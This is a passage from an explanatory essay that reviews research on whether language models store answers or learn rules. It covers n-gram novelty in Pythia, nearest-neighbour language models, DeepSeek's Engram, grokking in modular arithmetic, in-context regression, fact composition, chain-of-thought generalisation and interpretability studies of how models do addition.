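If a model worked by copying stored passages, long runs of its output should also appear in its training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) tested this with Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The researchers had the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, then searched the whole training set for every run of tokens in them. For comparison, they ran the same search on Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete.

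| Length of run | New in Pythia's text (%) | New in human text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8 | 5 |
| 10 tokens | 93 | 98 |
| 100 tokens | 99 | 100 |

Pythia produced new combinations of up to four tokens slightly more often than people did, but it also repeated longer runs more often. Many of these were software licences and standard lines of code. One 64-token run from the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

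In 2021 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found the reverse in smaller models trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Those models repeated short runs more often than people did and long runs less often. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and their training data may explain the difference. Within the Pythia family, larger models copied more.

The choice of human text for comparison matters too. A quarter of the documents that the Pile's creators set aside for testing share a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4 per cent match it for their full 1,000 tokens. Anyone who used these documents as the standard for original writing would hardly notice a model's copying.

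How the software picks tokens affects the originality of the text more than the size of the model does. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5, with the same model parameters, cut the share of new ten-token runs from 93 to 71 per cent.

These results rule out a model that mostly recites long passages, but not one that joins short pieces together, which is how "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model. Human writing looks much the same by this measure. At a typical point in Pythia's text, the longest run ending there that also occurred in the Pile was about six tokens long, compared with nearly five in human text. Counting familiar pieces therefore cannot distinguish a person composing a sentence from a machine stitching one together. Novelty is not a sign of quality either, since Merrill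 and colleagues point out that a meaningless repetition of one word can count as new.

### Searching by learned similarity

Exact matching is a poor test of the compressed table, which is supposed to blend similar but not identical cases. A nearest-neighbour language model is a better test. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes one built on top of a transformer with 247 million parameters.

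They ran the trained transformer over a body of text and, at every position, saved the vector it had computed for the context together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system computes the vector for the new context and finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to it. Each neighbour votes for the token that followed it, with a weight of e^(−d), where d is its squared distance from the new context. With two neighbours at values of d of 1 and 3, the nearer one would get 88 per cent of the vote. The system then blends the result with the transformer's own prediction:

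P = λ × P(neighbours) + (1 − λ) × P(transformer)

On Wikipedia text, the best value of λ was 0.25, so the neighbours counted for a quarter of the final prediction.

The advantage over exact matching is that different wordings can end up close together. "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" share few words, but the same book titles can follow either.

The neighbours cut the transformer's perplexity on Wikipedia test articles from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the store held only the 103 million tokens the transformer had already trained on. On a separate set of articles, neighbours lowered perplexity by 1.9 points, while blending in an n-gram model lowered it by only 0.2. In another experiment, a transformer trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a transformer trained on all 3 billion.

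The gains came mostly from rare material such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. One test passage described a nineteenth-century New Zealand rugby tour that had a significant impact on the "development" of the sport. The transformer alone gave "development" a probability of 0.124. The store contained a sentence about the same tour that mentioned its captain's lasting impact on "development", and the neighbours gave the word 0.998.

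Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the transformer could have done this by memorising more, without a separate store. They trained a second copy without dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network that makes memorising harder. The copy learned to predict every token of its training text perfectly, but its perplexity on new text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the original. Blending the two lowered the original's perplexity by only 0.1. So at this scale, memorising everything in the parameters made the model worse at representing which contexts are alike, while using an external store did not.

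Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that learning which contexts are similar may be easier than predicting the next word. Their results support a version of the account in which stored examples help with prediction but depend on a trained network to be useful.

### Where neighbours help and where they do not

Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better answers. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added nearest-neighbour stores to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 22 datasets. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews. The researchers filled the other with 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks to give the models the best chance on mathematical questions.

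Each store improved predictions of text similar to its contents and worsened predictions of other text. The table gives some of the scores for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The first two tasks are deciding whether a product review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. Geng and colleagues class both as solvable by pattern matching. The other tasks require several steps or pieces of information.

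| Test | Model alone | With general store | With mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 79.10 | 80.45 | 79.40 |
| Sentence entailment (RTE) | 70.76 | 61.37 | 70.76 |
| Two-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 25.14 | 24.48 | 24.63 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 44.88 | 43.94 | 43.26 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.72 | 44.28 | 45.63 |

Across the three models, a store improved scores at least slightly on most of the pattern-matching tests, though it could also lower them, as in the second row. On the reasoning tests it usually lowered the score, but often by less than a point. This is stronger evidence that neighbours did not help with reasoning than that they hurt it.

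The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. When asked how many instruments are in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the model alone correctly answered 11. Adding the neighbours changed the answer to 10. These were passages in which a number came next, such as a travel time in a route-planning exercise. The neighbours correctly indicated that a number was needed, but no stored passage counted these instruments.

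Another question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia has these two facts in separate places. The store returned only people from *Stargate SG-1*, and the system named one who had not been in *Twin Peaks*. A passage could count as a neighbour by resembling only part of the question, and the voting did not combine the two facts.

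Geng and colleagues also tested whether better searching would solve the problem. They built stores that included the test questions and answers, and made sure the right answer was among the neighbours. Llama 3's score rose from 55.8 to 95.6 per cent on multiple-choice science questions, but only from 25.1 to 49.9 per cent on the two-step factual ones. Other neighbours, or the transformer's own prediction, could still outweigh the right answer.

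This directly tested the idea that blending the continuations of similar passages is enough for reasoning, and the idea did badly. But the stores were far smaller than a modern training set, and the researchers did not try larger models. A defender could also say that a language model blends whole methods of solution, whereas these stores could blend only single next tokens. And Llama 3 got nearly 46 per cent of the school mathematics questions right with no store attached. Geng and colleagues show that this kind of lookup cannot improve on that figure, but their scores do not show how the model reached it.

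### Lookup memory inside a large model

Developers can also build a store into a model before training, rather than attaching one to a finished model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe one such design, Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary transformers waste computation on material that a table could supply. For example, a name of several tokens always refers to the same thing, but a transformer has to reassemble it in its early layers each time it appears.

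Engram uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to turn the last few tokens into positions in a large table. Each position holds a vector learned in training. Different token sequences can share a position, which keeps the table to a manageable size but means that a lookup sometimes returns irrelevant information. The model therefore compares the retrieved vector with what it has computed from the whole context so far, and multiplies the vector by a number between 0 and 1 based on that comparison. If "Mercury" came up in a passage about thermometers, a vector suited to the planet should get a number close to 0. The transformer then uses the result in the rest of its computation.

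Cheng and colleagues then tested how much of a model should be a lookup table. Their models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, so about 90 per cent of the parameters are idle at any moment. They replaced some of the idle sub-networks with table entries, keeping the total size and amount of computation fixed. The models predicted text best when the table took up 20 to 25 per cent of the idle parameters, or about a fifth of all parameters. At 60 per cent, they did about as well as with no table, and above that they did worse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime".

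Prediction error fell only slightly, from 1.7248 to 1.7109 in the larger of the two sizes tested. Test scores improved more. A model with 27 billion parameters and an Engram table beat one of the same size without the table by 3.4 points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 5 points on BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and 2.4 points on competition mathematics.

Engram uses lookup differently from a nearest-neighbour store, which helps explain the surprising result that its table of short phrases helps more with reasoning than with knowledge. A nearest-neighbour store contributes directly to the answer after the transformer has finished, while Engram supplies information early on for the rest of the network to use. Cheng and colleagues found that the model's early layers no longer had to reconstruct fixed phrases, which in effect left more layers for harder work. More of the model's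 attention, the mechanism that mixes information between tokens, was also available for distant parts of the text. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a long document, the score rose from 84.2 to 97.0.

The best split of idle parameters between Engram's table and its sub-networks does not measure how much of an ordinary model is a lookup table. The sub-networks can store facts as well as compute, and a transformer without a separate table has to use the same parameters for both.

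## Training experiments in which models store answers or learn rules

A chatbot's training text is so large that nobody can be sure it did not contain a given answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on data they made themselves. They then know which answers a model could have stored, and can test it on questions whose answers were not in the training data.

### Filling in a table of sums

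Many of these experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The complete table of answers is small, so a model can get its training questions right either by storing the answers or by learning the rule.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97. They used half of the 9,312 possible equations for training and the other half for testing. They gave each number its own token, so the model could learn how the numbers were related, such as that 12 comes after 11, only from the equations.

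Within 1,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters, the model answered almost every training question correctly. After 100,000 steps, it still did little better than guessing on the test questions. Its test accuracy then climbed to nearly 100 per cent by about a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

After 10,000 training steps, the model was very like a lookup table. It answered the 4,656 questions in its training set correctly and guessed at the rest. After more training on the same questions, it learned to answer questions that it had no stored answers for.

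A rule with a short formula is not always easy for a transformer to learn. When the answer was x³ + xy² + y, again with a modulus of 97, the models memorised their training questions but did not learn to answer the rest, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. Power and colleagues gave them 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in the longest division run, so more training might have helped. With the same limit, models did learn a rule that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even.

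### Adding angles

High test accuracy shows that a model has done more than store answers, but it does not show how the model works out new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Its accuracy on those sums soon reached 100 per cent. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

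The trained model turns numbers into angles, adds the angles and turns the result back into a number. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. To add 50 and 80:

1. The number 50 becomes an angle of 159.3 degrees, and 80 becomes 254.9 degrees.
2. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees. A full turn is 360 degrees, so this is the same direction as 54.2 degrees.
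3. The number at 54.2 degrees is 17, which is correct because 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17.

The model represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using standard identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then scores every possible answer. An answer with the angle C gets a score based on

cos(A + B − C)

which reaches its highest value, 1, when C matches the sum of A and B.

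With only one circle, 16 and 18 would each score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 17. The model avoids such near-ties by using five circles. Adding one to a number moves it 14 places around the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the others. Only 17 scores 1 on all five, which would give it a total of 5 if the circles counted equally. 25 scores almost 1 on the circle with steps of 14 but almost −1 on the circle with steps of 35, and its total over all five would be about 1.4.

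Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by altering the model's scores. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles made the predictions much worse, while keeping only the contributions of all five cut the error by 70 per cent. The model therefore no longer needed any separately stored sums.

The model memorised its training sums during the first 1,400 passes. The angle method then formed gradually over the next 8,000 passes, while the error on unseen sums barely changed. Accuracy on those sums jumped only when the memorised answers faded. For thousands of passes, the model therefore contained both stored answers and a developing rule, but its test scores did not reveal the rule.

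Later work found the same method in other settings. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers learn modular multiplication by turning it into addition. With a modulus of 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, or 3. A model can therefore multiply by adding exponents around a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both grokking and the trigonometric method in an image-generating network that did modular arithmetic with pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions earlier work in which networks trained under different settings learned quite different mechanisms for the same sums.

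All these models predict missing entries in a fixed table. The addition model has tokens for only 113 numbers, so it can't be tested on larger ones. Its success is evidence that a transformer can learn a rule for new combinations of familiar numbers, but it doesn't show whether a transformer would extend column-by-column addition to longer numbers.

### The race between memorising and generalising

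A model can learn a rule without a long delay. When Power and colleagues trained models on more of the table, accuracy on training and test questions rose more nearly together. With less data, the delay grew quickly. In a task about rearranging five objects, when models trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing 1 per cent of the training data made the typical delay 40 to 50 per cent longer.

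Weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls all the parameters towards zero during training, more than halved the data the models needed to generalise compared with most of the other settings Power and colleagues tried. Nanda and colleagues think it favours the angle method because that method works with smaller parameters than memorising answers does. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced delayed generalisation on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

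Song and Ye, whose 2026 study also measured capacity, treat grokking as a race between memorisation and generalisation. They measured how long a model took to memorise random labels containing as much information as the answers to its training questions, and how long a model of the same size took to get 99 per cent of unseen division questions right.

The outcome depended on the size of the model. The smallest models learned neither the training questions nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule first and generalised without a delay. Models larger than these memorised the training questions first and generalised later. As model size increased, learning the rule took fewer passes through the training data, but the number of passes needed to memorise the questions fell even faster.

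Models memorised data quickly when it would fill only a small share of their capacity. According to Song and Ye's fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes to memorise data that would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 1,000 for data that would fill four tenths.

The model size at which the two times were equal was a good guide to where consistent delays began, although the delays began at about a third fewer parameters. Song and Ye also predicted that for a modulus above about 168, no size of model would show a delay in all ten of its training runs. This was roughly right, with five exceptions at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

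In these experiments, a larger model is more likely to go through a stage of pure memorisation. When it first gets nearly all its training questions right, it may only have stored the answers, though it can still learn the rule if training continues. A smaller model that reaches the same score can often already answer unseen questions.

### How many tasks it takes to learn a method

When a chatbot picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, it could be recognising a task from its training data or using a method that also works for new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to distinguish the two in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

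Each task in the experiment was a hidden list of eight numbers. To make an example, the researchers took eight random inputs, multiplied each by the corresponding hidden number, summed the results and added a small random error. The transformer saw a series of these examples and had to predict the output for the next set of inputs.

For this problem, mathematicians know the best strategies. If only the training tasks can occur, the best strategy is to blend them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The weight of each stored task is proportional to

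e^(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the random error. If any list of hidden numbers can occur, the best strategy is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden numbers from the examples and needs no stored tasks.

Suppose there is only one hidden number, and the stored tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4". The prompt pairs input 1 with output 2, and input 2 with output 4. The stored tasks have total squared errors of 5 and 20, so with the experiment's σ² of 0.25, almost all the weight goes to "multiply by 1". For an input of 3, the blend predicts 3. Ridge regression predicts 5.7, close to the right answer of 6.

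With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the blend, doing very well on known tasks but poorly on new ones. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well on new tasks as ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the blend below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it.

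The researchers also compared the transformer with a smoothed blend of the stored tasks, which directly tests the compressed table. They spread each stored task out to cover similar ones, and chose the amount of smoothing that worked best on new tasks. Even after training on a moderate number of tasks, the transformer did better on new tasks than this blend. Blending stored tasks explains what the transformer did after training on few tasks, but not after training on many.

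The tipping point also rose more slowly than the compressed table would suggest. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers, whereas covering all possible lists with close stored neighbours would take exponentially more tasks as the lists got longer. Weight decay lowered the tipping point but made the predictions worse. Adding layers to a smaller transformer raised the tipping point, so models with more capacity needed a greater variety of tasks before they stopped relying on the training tasks.

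However, the new tasks used the same kind of formula with different hidden numbers, so the experiment tests generalisation only to new tasks of a familiar kind.

### Combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used invented facts to test models on less familiar cases. One task was composition, which joins two facts in a chain. If Ann's boss is Ben and Ben was born in Rome, then Ann's boss was born in Rome. The other was comparison, such as using two people's ages to say who is older.

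To test composition, the researchers invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them, then put 95 per cent of the facts in one group and 5 per cent in another. The training data included every fact. It also included many two-fact combinations from the larger group but none from the smaller one, so the model learned the smaller group's facts without seeing any of them used in a chain.

After 14,000 steps, the model got more than 99 per cent of its training data right, but at most 9.2 per cent of the unseen combinations from the larger group. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of those right too. It never learned to combine facts from the smaller group, even after 2 million steps. On the comparison task, though, it succeeded with both groups after extended training.

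Wang and colleagues explained the difference by examining the trained models. In composition, the lower layers find the first fact, that Ann's boss is Ben, and the upper layers then find Ben's birthplace. The layers of a standard transformer have separate parameters, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training gave them copies only of facts that had appeared as the second link in a chain, so they had no copies of the facts in the smaller group. In comparison, the lower layers find both ages together, so one copy of each fact is enough.

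The composition model has thus learned a procedure that can use only some of the facts it has stored. This is worse than Cunningham's behavioural claim would predict for a task made of common parts, since the model knew both facts and had practised chaining thousands of others. However, it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that first wrote down "Ben" could in principle use its lower layers again to find his birthplace.

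The variety of training combinations was decisive here too. With 7.2 combinations for each of the 38,000 facts in the larger group, a table would need about 312,000 entries to store both the facts and the combinations. The two-step procedure needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 entries. Wang and colleagues think this saving is why training eventually favours the procedure. When they raised the ratio to 18 combinations per fact, the model correctly answered 96.7 per cent of the unseen combinations from the larger group before it had finished learning its training data. Adding more entities and facts at the same ratio did not have this effect.

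In a harder version of the comparison task, the researchers left the values for some entities out of the training data and included only comparisons between those entities and others. The model had to combine several of these comparisons to answer each test question. It got 99.3 per cent right, compared with the third expected from guessing. The researchers also examined the model's internals and found that it had inferred most of the missing values.

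Letting layers share parameters improved composition with the smaller group, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share parameters in this way. It found that on familiar kinds of data, models follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking, and that grokking fits memorised facts into this path. Wang and colleagues thought instead that before grokking, a model mostly links each question directly to its memorised answer. The two studies used different architectures, so both may be right about the models they tested. The 2026 study also found that grokked models did not always transfer the skill to new facts as expected.

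### Written steps on unfamiliar combinations

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether such steps carry over to unfamiliar tasks. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters with two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

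The models got every problem completely right on combinations of operations from the training data. They got 0.01 per cent right on a new combination of the same two operations, and none right when the test involved an operation missing from the training data. The table lists the written steps and the final answers separately.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Steps correct (%) | Answer correct (%) |
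|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100 | 0.01 |
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100 | 0.01 |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0 | 100 |
| Move–replace | Replace–move | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the models wrote the right intermediate string but then gave the wrong answer, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to imitation of the most similar combination in training. In the second row, the two replacements together move each letter 26 places around the alphabet and restore the original string, so the model could have answered correctly by copying the input. In the last two rows, the models wrote the steps in the order they had learned, which was the wrong order for the task, but got the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result.

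Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to bring the length back to four. The compressed-table account predicts such failures on cases beyond the stored ones. Results also got worse as test cases moved further from the training data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' output scored 0.69 for a new combination of known operations and 0.29 when the training data had included only the other operation.

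Zhao and colleagues also prove that a model's expected error on a test is, with high probability, at most

training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The limit allows the error to grow with Δ but does not show that it must. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, so it no longer restricts the error.

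The models also quickly learned to handle an unseen combination when the researchers trained them further and included about 0.015 per cent of the data for it. A table with a separate answer for each string would need far more examples. The models seem to have learned reusable procedures for the operations but tied them too closely to the few combinations in their training data. That data covered at most three combinations, much less variety than Raventós and colleagues' transformer needed before it could solve new tasks.

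### Memorising puzzles while getting better at them

A language model that already has many skills may learn differently from one trained from scratch. In 2024, Chulin Xie and colleagues gave language models further training on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In a simple puzzle, A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are both knights. If B were telling the truth, A would be a knight who had made a false statement, which is impossible. B is therefore a knave, so A's statement is true and A is a knight.

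After the training, the models solved nearly all the puzzles they had practised on but often failed when the researchers changed a puzzle slightly. Taken alone, this suggests that the models had memorised answers, but the same training also made them better at new puzzles.

Memorising some examples may even help a network generalise. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes experiments in which repeating some examples helped a network more quickly learn a mechanism that also worked on other examples. The essay compares this with children memorising multiplication tables while they learn mathematics, but leaves open whether the tables help them grasp the principles.

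### From small models to large ones

Experiments with small models on artificial tasks show that an ordinary transformer can learn a rule that covers cases it never saw, but it can also store answers or learn a procedure that works only for some facts. Knowing that a chatbot is a transformer is therefore not enough to tell which of these it uses for a given task.

The training conditions also differ too much for the numbers from these experiments to apply to large language models. The addition model saw nearly a third of all possible sums, thousands of times each, whereas a large language model sees a tiny fraction of all possible texts and sees most of its training text only a few times. It may never have time to memorise examples of a rare skill and then replace them with a rule. But the training text contains a great many different examples of common skills such as addition, and in these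 experiments such variety often led models to learn a rule with little or no delay.

Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text. A recipe and a shopping list might belong to one task or two, so we can't use their threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks to judge whether a chatbot's training data are varied enough.

Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by training models with up to 3 billion parameters and further training two existing models with 8 and 14 billion. Performance declined in similar ways. But the larger models were also working with invented operations, which they had answered at random before the extra training. The researchers concede that they could not measure how far an ordinary question is from a commercial model's training data, because developers keep those data private.

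A large model also learns many skills with the same parameters. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand a one-layer model that did one kind of sum, and their measurements were specific to that task. A similar mechanism may be harder to find in a large model, where it may be mixed up with many others and where the model may have memorised some of the answers.

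## What trained models contain and which training texts they draw on

Researchers can study how a large model reaches an answer by examining the numbers it computes along the way, or by estimating which training documents the answer depends on. Both methods give more direct evidence about the lookup-table account than test scores do, because their results should differ depending on whether the model retrieves a stored answer or works one out.

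### Identifying a component and changing it

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, that is high for some inputs and low or zero for others.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can collect the texts that activate it most and look for common features. They can also train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. If the probe's predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

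Researchers therefore also change the component and see how the output changes. They can set its activation to zero or replace it with the activation from a different prompt. Suppose a model is answering "3 + 4 =" and a researcher replaces one component's activation with the one from "5 + 1 =". If the answer moves from 7 towards 6, that component affects the result.

### Layers that work like a store

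Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argue that they work rather like a store. Each neuron has a key, which the layer compares with the current token's vector, and a value, which the layer adds to its output if the key matches. Leaving out a constant, the output is

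m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where the v's are the values and each m measures how well the corresponding key matches, with poor matches counting as zero. The formula resembles the weighted average in nearest-neighbour prediction, except that the weights need not add up to one and the keys are patterns learned in training rather than saved examples.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and found the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each one. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the lowest nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns more often concerned meaning. One key responded to passages about television programmes, and another to texts that broke off in the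 middle of a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to".

If the layers stored passages with their continuations, each value should favour the token that followed the text its key matched best. In the upper layers, this happened for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent, but nearly all the neurons still did not show the pattern.

The neurons also act together. A typical text activated hundreds of them in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. This is closer to the compressed table, which blends many records, than to a store that returns one. But the layer blends patterns rather than records, and an upper layer can match a pattern like "unfinished time range" only after the earlier layers have done a good deal of processing.

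The key-value description fits any feed-forward layer of this design, even one with random parameters, so it does not by itself show that a model retrieves answers. Whether it does depends on what the keys respond to. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports examining the keys directly, since it finds them almost as easy to interpret as the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to separate a model's activity into meaningful parts.

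### Adding 36 and 59

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute has 30 million units called features, which are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. They traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting explanation by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

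When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 60 to something near 36, and then to one for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in a small table: if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the sum ends in 5. The estimate is off by 3, but combining the two results still gives 95, because that is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

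When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it looked something up.

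A table of whole answers for adding any two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries. The model's entry for 6 and 9, a feature for adding numbers that end in those digits, applies to 200 of those sums, counting both orders. The model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of academic references, the feature became active when the model had to give the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Altering the entry for 36 + 59 in a table of whole answers would have no effect on a reference list. The same feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to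 be minute 45.

This is similar to Levesque's Book B, which uses one table of digit sums for every column of every list. But the model estimates the size of the sum instead of carrying digits from column to column, and the estimate relies on further table-like features, such as the one for numbers near 36 and 60. Nothing in the circuit guarantees that it would work for forty-digit numbers.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 favour the answer 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model answers 27.

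Retrieval and multi-step processing can contribute to the same answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. It answered Sacramento when they replaced the Texas features with those for California, so it was using the intermediate step. They also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route.

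These examples were chosen because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then reveals only a small part of what the model does. The substitute reproduces the feed-forward layers imperfectly. It also takes the attention layers' behaviour as given, so the method can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

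### Arithmetic from partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues report less tidy results from four open models: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and the older Pythia and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the neurons that contributed most to the right answer.

About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 3,200 per operation, were enough to account for most of the smaller Llama model's performance on each of the four operations. Since there are about 500,000 additions with numbers and answers from 0 to 1,000, each neuron must contribute to many sums. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a simple pattern. One was active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first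 number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range.

None of these partial rules determines the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. For instance, an answer between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178, and another rule could decide between these. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. They describe the heuristics as memorised, but place the whole mechanism between memorising answers and following an algorithm.

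They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one kind of heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The models could often still answer because several heuristics supported the same result. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

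On the problems it got wrong, the smaller Llama model had slightly more relevant heuristics on average than on those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. A single procedure that worked for every number would not fail in this way.

The heuristics in Pythia built up gradually over training, and the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced. The small models, by contrast, first memorised modular sums and later switched to a rule. However, the earliest version of Pythia the researchers studied could already do arithmetic well, so Pythia might have briefly memorised sums before that point.

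In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for a more orderly method. They report that three mid-sized models, including GPT-J, represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. A point's height can represent a number's size, and its direction can represent the remainder after full turns, such as the last digit if a turn takes ten steps. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into one for the sum, much as the small models trained on modular addition combined angles.

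Both teams studied GPT-J, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues consider such wave-like representations real but only part of the mechanism. A neuron that reads a helix could look like a heuristic, because it might respond to every number that ends in 8 or lies within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues chose their categories by looking for patterns that people recognise, so they may have split one mechanism into many. They also studied models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit, and they asked for the answer without any written steps.

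All these descriptions count against the idea that models store a separate entry for each sum, but they differ on whether the method should extend to larger numbers. A collection of heuristics learned for numbers up to 1,000 has no obvious way to handle larger ones, but a general procedure should be able to.

### Removing what recitation depends on

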